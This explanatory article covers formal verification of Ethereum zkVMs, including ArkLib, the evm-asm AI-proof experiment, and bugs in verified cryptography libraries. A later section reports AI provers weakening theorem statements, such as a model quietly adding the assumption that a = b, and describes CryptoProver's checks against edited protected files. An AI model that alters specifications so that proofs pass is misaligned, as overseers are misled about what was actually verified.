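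ArkLib is a Lean library for theorems of this kind, begun by Devon Tuma, Quang Dao and zkSecurity with a grant from the project. It treats a proof system as a series of reductions, each of which replaces a claim with one that is easier to check. FRI, a protocol at the heart of many STARKs, is an example. The prover has to show that a long list of numbers comes from a polynomial f of low degree, which will not be the case if the execution trace breaks a constraint. Any polynomial splits into even and odd parts:

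f(X) = g(X²) + X·h(X²).

The validator supplies a random number β, and the prover continues with g + βh, which has half as many coefficients. After 20 rounds, a polynomial with about a million coefficients has shrunk to a single number. Cheating can succeed in a round only if β is an unlucky choice. If the chance of that is at most ε₁ in the first round, ε₂ in the second and so on, the chance that cheating succeeds anywhere in the protocol is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε₂₀. The goal of ArkLib is to prove such composition rules once, so that others can assemble the security proof of a new system from existing pieces.

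In practice, thousands of validators cannot each send the prover random numbers, so the prover computes β by hashing everything produced up to that point, a technique called Fiat–Shamir. If a programmer leaves a value out of the hash, an attacker can choose that value to fit β after seeing it. To reason about such attackers, ArkLib relies on VCV-io, a library for describing adversaries who make random choices and query a hash function.

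Much of this is unfinished. *Isabelle/STARK*, an August 2026 paper on a similar effort in a different proof assistant, lists FRI, Fiat–Shamir and Merkle commitments (which use hashes to fix a large table in advance) among ArkLib's "development targets". Contributors have completed proofs of the composition rules and of sum-check, a protocol for checking a very large sum without adding it up, but these are in a proposed rewrite of ArkLib that had 22 gaps elsewhere. The library also has an old and a new way of representing protocols, and according to Lean's page on ArkLib, a theorem about one does not carry over to the other. Least Authority's *Advancing zkVMs with Formal Verification* describes a grant for STIR and WHIR, two newer alternatives to FRI, that covers a detailed plan for the proofs but not the proofs themselves, which are left for later.

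A finished theorem about FRI would still be about mathematics, whereas validators run code. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, connected the two for a single step of Plonky3, a Rust toolkit on which several zkVMs depend. The code computes

(f(x) + f(−x) + β·(f(x) − f(−x))/x) / 2.

Substituting g and h gives g(x²) + β·h(x²), the value that the next round of FRI requires. Klaus and colleagues proved in Lean that the code returns this value and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. The proof covers a simplified version of Plonky3's function, which they wrote because their translation tool could not handle the original. They judged the two versions equivalent but did not prove it.

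### Proofs about software that keeps changing

Hicks (2026), in *Verifying zkEVMs*, calls the software his teams are verifying a "large, complex, and unstable stack". Some of the instability comes from the mathematics. A STARK verifier checks the prover's list of polynomial values at only a few random positions. To make cheating easier to detect, the prover lists more values than are needed to determine the polynomial, say four times as many. Researchers could prove that a cheat survives each check with probability at most about 1/2, but many teams relied on conjectures that put it near 1/4. With fifty checks, the conjectured figure gives 100 bits of security, since (1/4)⁵⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while the proved bound gives 50 bits.

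When researchers disproved some of these conjectures in 2025, the true security level of such a system became uncertain. It may still be above 50 bits, because nobody has shown an attack strong enough to bring it that low. A team can get back to 100 bits without any conjecture by making 100 checks, but each check makes the proof longer, and proofs have to travel quickly between thousands of computers.

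In December 2025 Kadianakis therefore set targets for security and size together. By the end of May 2026, zkVM teams were to reach 100 bits of provable security with proofs of at most 600 KiB. By the end of the year they were to reach 128 bits with proofs of at most 300 KiB, and to supply a formal argument that their recursion, in which proofs check other proofs, is sound. The Foundation provided soundcalc, a program that estimates security from a zkVM's settings, so that all teams would use the same method. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) brought the final deadline forward to early December and asked for papers explaining how each zkVM's parts fit together, since parts that are sound separately may be unsound together.

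At least one team appears to have met the May figures. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) announced in April 100 bits of provable security and proofs under 300 kB. SP1 Hypercube was close. L2BEAT, a site that monitors Ethereum-based networks, reports a soundcalc estimate of 98 bits for it.

There is little evidence about the field as a whole. The Ethereum Foundation's *Track Progress*, updated on 2 November 2026, lists three zkVMs, LambdaVM, OpenVM and ZisK, each of which passed all 72 RISC-V instruction tests. That is an improvement on April, when *Update on Project 7* (Gunton, 2026) reported many bugs and compliance problems across three zkVMs. But the Foundation had not yet made soundcalc an active requirement for inclusion, and the table gives no security levels, so readers cannot tell from it how many teams met the May target or whether any were near 128 bits.

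The October trial on Sepolia tested speed, producing more than 36,000 proofs using OpenVM with two Ethereum clients, ethrex and reth. According to EconoTimes, the engineer, Tau Lepton, advised validators to keep running their usual software and not to use the proofs when voting yet. Producing thousands of honest proofs reveals little about whether a dishonest one could succeed. The Ethereum Foundation's similarly cautious proposal for optional proofs changes nothing for validators who do not opt in.

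Verified zkEVM has been slow to move from building tools to verifying software in use. The Foundation expected this second stage to begin in early 2025. In March 2026 it was still preparing, and had closed applications in the meantime. The delay is understandable, because a proof may have to be redone if developers soon replace the code it covers. Rosa Del Mar's *Assurance Boundaries* (2026), a machine-made summary of an interview with Hicks on the podcast Zero Knowledge, lists the lack of a reliable system for redoing proofs after every change as an open problem. Without such a system, a company can truthfully advertise a proof of a version that is no longer in use.

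Hicks's team is now also verifying parts of the signature system that may replace the one Ethereum's validators use, which Buterin no longer considers comfortably safe. Many of the current signatures can be merged into one, but hash-based signatures can't, so leanMultisig would use a SNARK to show that a large group of validators had all signed. Someone who could forge that SNARK could fabricate votes. The SNARK runs on leanVM, a small virtual machine designed for the purpose and unrelated to the Lean proof assistant. A Lean version, leanerVM, had a theorem about part of the protocol by early November 2026, with further work awaiting review, according to the references in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026).

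### How much of the work AI does

Verified zkEVM began as a project for human proof engineers, and its tracks and grants do not depend on AI. The share of proofs AI has written since then is hard to estimate, because the kernel checks all proofs the same way and contributors do not have to record how they produced them.

Klaus and colleagues give the most detailed account. In February 2026 Aleph, an AI prover from the company Logical Intelligence, proved two theorems about a Plonky3 function that decides how many FRI halvings to combine in one round. The first is that this number never exceeds the permitted maximum, and the second is that it never overshoots the final size. Four related theorems were still unproved in May. Aleph handled program branches and simple arithmetic well. People still wrote the specifications, chose the mathematical concepts and found the loop invariants, which are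 statements that stay true each time a program repeats a block of code. Two theorems are a small sample, and models have improved since February.

According to Rosa Del Mar, scripts list missing proofs as open tasks, and contributors use Claude or OpenAI's Codex to fill them in. An AI model from Logical Intelligence also proved the Polishchuk–Spielman theorem, a result about polynomials used in this kind of cryptography, in about eight hours for roughly 200 dollars.

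AI has also helped to check specifications. After the JALR bug was discovered, Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem about SP1 with its assumptions and judge whether each made sense for RISC-V. The audit found the contradictory SLTI theorem and the instructions that had been compared with the wrong specification, all of which the kernel had accepted. In evm-asm, another of the project's repositories, AI writes the program as well as its proofs.

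## What an AI-written proof guarantees: the evm-asm experiment

Yoichi Hirai of the security firm zkSecurity started evm-asm in February 2026. He aims to produce a guest program that AI agents write directly in RISC-V instructions, together with a Lean proof that the program follows Ethereum's rules. Programmers largely gave up writing such low-level code decades ago because it is hard to read. With this method, they only have to read a slow, clear version of the program. According to Buterin, a proof shows that the fast and readable versions are equivalent, so users can check the proof once and run the fast version from then on.

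Hirai presents the method in zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to trust a compiler. Guest programs are usually written in Rust, and a compiler bug could change what the program does without invalidating the cryptographic proof.

Hirai considered using a compiler that comes with its own correctness proof. CompCert, a verified C compiler, produces code about 20% slower than the ordinary compiler GCC at a high optimisation setting, according to CompCert's website. That is a serious drawback when a prover has only seconds per block. Code from another verified compiler, CakeML, periodically clears out unused memory, and the prover would have to prove those steps too. Rust has no finished language specification, so it is not entirely clear what a Rust program means. RISC-V instructions are much easier to reason about because they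 only change registers and memory.

The idea comes from a 2013 paper about using the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to write low-level code. Hirai read the paper about ten years ago but never tried the idea because writing the proofs by hand would have taken too long.

### The AND theorem

The EVM's AND instruction compares two numbers bit by bit and puts a 1 wherever both have a 1, so 1100 AND 1010 is 1000. Ethereum's numbers have 256 bits but the RISC-V registers have 64, so evm-asm stores each number as four pieces. The numbers sit on a stack in memory, and register x12 holds the address of the top one. If a is on top and b is below it, the code for the first piece amounts to this:

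```
LD  x7, 0(x12)     # load a piece of a
LD  x6, 32(x12)    # load the matching piece of b
AND x7, x7, x6     # combine them
SD  x7, 32(x12)    # store the result over b
```

The other three pieces need the same four instructions at different addresses, which brings the total to 16. One more instruction adds 32 to x12, so that the result becomes the top of the stack. Each of the 17 instructions takes 4 bytes, for a total of 68 bytes.

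The theorem assumes that this code is in memory at an address called base and that the processor is about to run its first instruction. It also assumes that x12 holds a valid address s, with a stored at s and b at s + 32. It then guarantees that the processor reaches base + 68 after at most 17 steps, and that

x12 = s + 32, memory at s = a, memory at s + 32 = a AND b.

This holds for all 2^512 pairs of numbers. The theorem also rules out the code overwriting unrelated data, such as somebody's balance. Under the definition given in *Why Lean?*, a set of notes on Lean projects, any fact R about the registers and memory outside the theorem's description must still be true after the code runs if it was true before.

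The proof for AND handles each 64-bit piece separately and then joins the results. Addition is harder because one piece can carry into the next. Registers wrap around, so the code detects a carry by checking whether the sum is smaller than one of the numbers it added. Addition takes 30 instructions. If the code dropped the carry from the first piece, adding 1 to 2^64 − 1 would give 0 instead of 2^64, and Lean would reject any proof that the code adds correctly.

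The step limits add up, so an AND followed by an addition takes at most 17 + 30 = 47 steps. Such totals help developers keep a program within a zkVM's limits and set gas prices that reflect the real work. But the theorem about AND assumes that two numbers are on the stack, so it guarantees nothing about a faulty contract that calls AND on an empty stack. It also does not cover charging for gas.

### What evm-asm had proved by late November 2026

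Reservoir's *evm.asm*, the project's page in the index of Lean packages, reports that the verified part has no `sorry` placeholders and no added axioms. The project has wired 91 EVM instructions into a small interpreter and has proofs for 13 of the handlers, the code the interpreter runs for each instruction. More routines than that have their own proofs, and *Why Lean?* counted at least 52 in May.

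A program can have no `sorry` and still be mostly unproved, because `sorry` marks a missing proof only where somebody has stated a theorem. Much of evm-asm's code for decoding transactions, looking up accounts and checking block headers has no theorems yet. The project tests this code by running it on an emulator and comparing the results with Ethereum's reference program in Python. So evm-asm has proofs for many parts of an EVM, but not for a program that checks a block.

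The page is inconsistent about whether the project's definitions of RISC-V instructions have been checked against the official specification. A warning near the top describes them as "vibe-generated", meaning that an AI wrote them with little human scrutiny, and as never validated against the specification. Further down, the page describes proofs that tie the definitions to the official Sail model. The later description is almost certainly the current one, because the project has finished importing the Sail model and the warning seems out of date on another point too. According to the warning, nobody has tested the code against the EVM, but the page goes on to describe such tests.

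But the proofs may not cover every instruction. *L1-zkEVM breakout #03, April 8, 2026* (2026), a summary of a developers' call, lists 24 of 55 RISC-V instructions as covered. *L1-zkEVM breakout #05, June 10, 2026* (2026) reports further progress on RISC-V compliance.

The experiment does show how fast AI can produce proofs. Hirai reported 200 to 600 commits, or saved changes, per day, and often approved them on a phone. *Why Lean?* counted about 4,550 commits in May, an average of at least 147 a day, and 1.8 million lines of Lean. Commits are a poor measure of progress, though, because many reorganised existing proofs, and the agents spent some of their time on a sophisticated division algorithm that Hirai did not expect to need. The agents also sometimes made mistakes, but noticed them when a proof got stuck.

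Much of this work may never reach Ethereum, because the project is reconsidering its direction in light of Pancake, a language for low-level systems code with a compiler proven to preserve a program's meaning. Pancake builds on part of CakeML, the compiler Hirai had passed over. People could write the guest program in Pancake, which is more readable than assembly, and rely on one proof about the compiler instead of having AI prove thousands of assembly routines correct.

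### The gap between a proof and an intention

Anyone who knows what AND means can check the specification of AND. A specification for checking a whole block is far longer, and evm-asm's is a Lean translation of Ethereum's reference program. The project calls this translation "untrusted" and considers it circular to use it as evidence that the guest program is correct. If the translation left out the check that a sender has enough ether, and an AI wrote the guest program to match, Lean would accept a proof that the two agree, and users could spend ether they do not have.

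The project is therefore looking for a specification from somebody else. It should give a set of allowed outputs for each input, because existing guest programs differ in how they treat some malformed inputs. The set should always include the reference program's answer, and where Ethereum has an official test, it should contain only the expected answer.

Buterin acknowledges that even ten provably equivalent EVMs could share a flaw that lets a thief drain everyone's ether. He thinks this is much less likely than such a flaw in one of today's EVMs. That seems right if many people have independently read the specification, but less so if an AI wrote it and nobody has read it closely.

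An AI can also change the specification while it works. Leanstral, a fairly small open-weight model trained for Lean that Buterin runs on his laptop, once gave him an easier theorem than he had asked for. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, calls this kind of error "particularly insidious". For example, a model that struggled with the AND theorem could add the assumption that a = b. The result would then be a, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of a nearly useless theorem.

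One remedy is to stop the model from editing the statement. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which starts from a fixed description of what the code should do and checks whether the AI has changed any protected files or copied old proofs from the project's history. CryptoProver wrote the proofs for full functional verification in 11.4 hours, for about $467 in model fees. But it verified only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

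### Bugs in verified software

Those special instructions led to a bug in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that the library produced different keys and signatures on different computers from the same starting data. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), some ARM processors lacked an instruction that libcrux used for hashing, and the unverified code that replaced it passed the wrong arguments.

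Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, examines this bug and others in Cryspen's libraries. Of 13 bugs, nine were in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs. Kobeissi sorts such failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* describes in words. Two CompCert bugs that Buterin cites also fit the scheme:

| Cause | Example |
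|---|---|
| The model of the processor differs from the processor | libcrux's faulty substitute for an ARM instruction; a CompCert bug on PowerPC |
| Code that uses a verified part omits a check or mishandles an error | One malformed message could crash a program that used Cryspen's libcrux-psq |
| The specification leaves out a requirement | libcrux allowed two valid forms of the same signature, which some cryptocurrencies forbid |
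| Code that connects verified parts is wrong | libcrux discarded 5 bits of randomness when generating some keys; a version of CompCert printed the wrong instruction |
| The specification or proof is wrong | libcrux's specification rounded numbers incorrectly |

The PowerPC bug arose because CompCert assigned −44,432 to a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing below −32,768. CompCert's model of the processor didn't include this limit. In the printing bug, a variant called CompCert-KVX printed "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite answer for every bit. The same kind of bug could happen in evm-asm, because the project prints its verified instructions as text before an ordinary assembler turns them into a runnable file. The project tests its printing code, but the assembler remains part of the trusted computing base.

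Hirai's approach does avoid another weakness. Kobeissi (2026) found in *Verification Facade* that the tool Cryspen uses to translate Rust for a proof assistant can distort the program, so the proof covers something slightly different from the Rust code. evm-asm needs no such translation because its instructions are already Lean objects.

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, taking responsibility for the ARM bug and stressing that libcrux's guarantees cover only its verified modules. Bhargavan added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

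Kobeissi's company answered the same day with three errors, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). The rounding error is the easiest to follow. ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key, shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand a number y, it calculates

(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.

Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1). When d = 1 and y = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 1664/2 = 832. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification would have exposed the error, but nobody noticed it because the build system accepted the relevant proof without checking it.

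The code rounded correctly, so the error did not harm users, and Bhargavan's statement is defensible if it refers only to code. But Cryspen's documentation listed that part as verified, and users would reasonably have assumed that someone had checked the proof. Kobeissi's company sells security audits and was in an open dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can repeat the calculation. Cryspen has since fixed two further errors and credited their discoverer, according to Symbolic Software (2026).

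Most of these failures have practical remedies. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon checks its proofs automatically and documents what they cover. For code that depends on special processor instructions, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) compares each instruction's modelled result with its result on real hardware. This kind of test might have caught libcrux's ARM bug if someone had run it on a processor that needed the substitute code.

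Code that proofs do cover has done very well in testing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the tests that exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime also ran the AI-written compression library more than 105 million times without finding a memory error in its verified code. The tests did find that a 156-byte file could crash the program if it gave a false, enormous size for its contents. That bug was in the part that reads archives, for which no theorems had been proved.

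### Several descriptions of the same intention

Buterin considers a program correct if it behaves as its users think its developers intended. Nobody can write a complete human intention in Lean, so no proof can establish correctness in that sense. He proposes describing the intention in several ways and having a computer check that the descriptions agree. Programmers already do this when they write a formula, declare what kinds of values it accepts and add a few tests. Formal verification lets them add as many more descriptions as they like, including a readable version of the program or a list of properties suggested by friends.

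This would have caught the mistyped Fibonacci program from earlier, which began 3, 3, 6. It satisfied the theorem about odd and even numbers, but it would have failed a test that the third number is 2. But the descriptions have to be independent, because if one AI misunderstands a rule and then writes the program, the specification and the tests, all three may contain the same mistake. This is why evm-asm needs an outside specification.

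People also have to be able to read the theorems. Buterin cites a theorem about hash-based signatures that he considers barely readable. In these schemes a message becomes a list of digits, and the signature reveals a value on a chain of hashes for each digit. Anyone can move along a chain in one direction, so a forger could turn a signature on one message into a signature on another if every digit changed in that direction. To prevent this, the scheme adds a checksum that falls when the digits rise.

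If digits run from 0 to 3, the lists (2, 1) and (3, 1) are dangerous because the second is at least as large as the first in every position. The checksum adds up how far each digit is below 3, which gives 3 for the first list and 2 for the second. Appending it produces (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2), so neither list is at least as large as the other in every position. Buterin's theorem establishes this for any two different lists of the same length, using as many checksum digits as needed. A reader still has to know why this property matters, and that it is only one step towards showing that nobody can forge a signature.

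Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, recommends programming languages that can be described in a few pages, so that people can compare the Lean definitions with what they already know. *Why Lean?* cites a paper's estimate that people who trust Lean and its main mathematical library could skip reading 95 to 99% of a Lean project. Even if that held for evm-asm, which has 1.8 million lines, people would still have to read 18,000 to 90,000 of them.

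### Bugs that models find while proving

A precise statement can help an AI find bugs even before there is a proof. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives examples from Monad, a blockchain the company develops. Monad accepts transactions before it finishes executing earlier ones, so it relies on account balances from three blocks ago. It normally reserves 10 units of its currency in each account so that people can still pay their fees. Category Labs wanted to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee.

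One proposed design let users change the amount held back, but a bug in it broke this guarantee. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 missed the bug when asked to review the design, then found it when asked to prove the design correct in Rocq. GPT-5.4 found it by review alone that month, and so did Claude Opus 4.8 in June. Better models may therefore need to attempt a proof less often to find bugs like this one.

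Opus 4.8 repeatedly missed another bug, which had crashed a computer on Monad's test network. When given a formal specification of the code, it first sketched a mistaken proof. It found the bug only when asked to look for a counterexample, an input for which the code breaks the specification. The specification and the request for a counterexample helped more than the attempted proof.

Category Labs warns that this handful of trials is too small for firm conclusions. It also chose bugs it already knew about, several of which its own proofs had uncovered, so the trials are weak evidence of how many bugs review would catch that proof would miss. In one trial, Claude missed the bug that a proof had found but spotted a real one in a function that nobody had tried to prove correct.

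Category Labs now writes the theorem, asks a model for counterexamples and fixes the design before asking for a proof. Its agents had sometimes spent days trying to prove false theorems, yet found a counterexample at once when someone asked for one.
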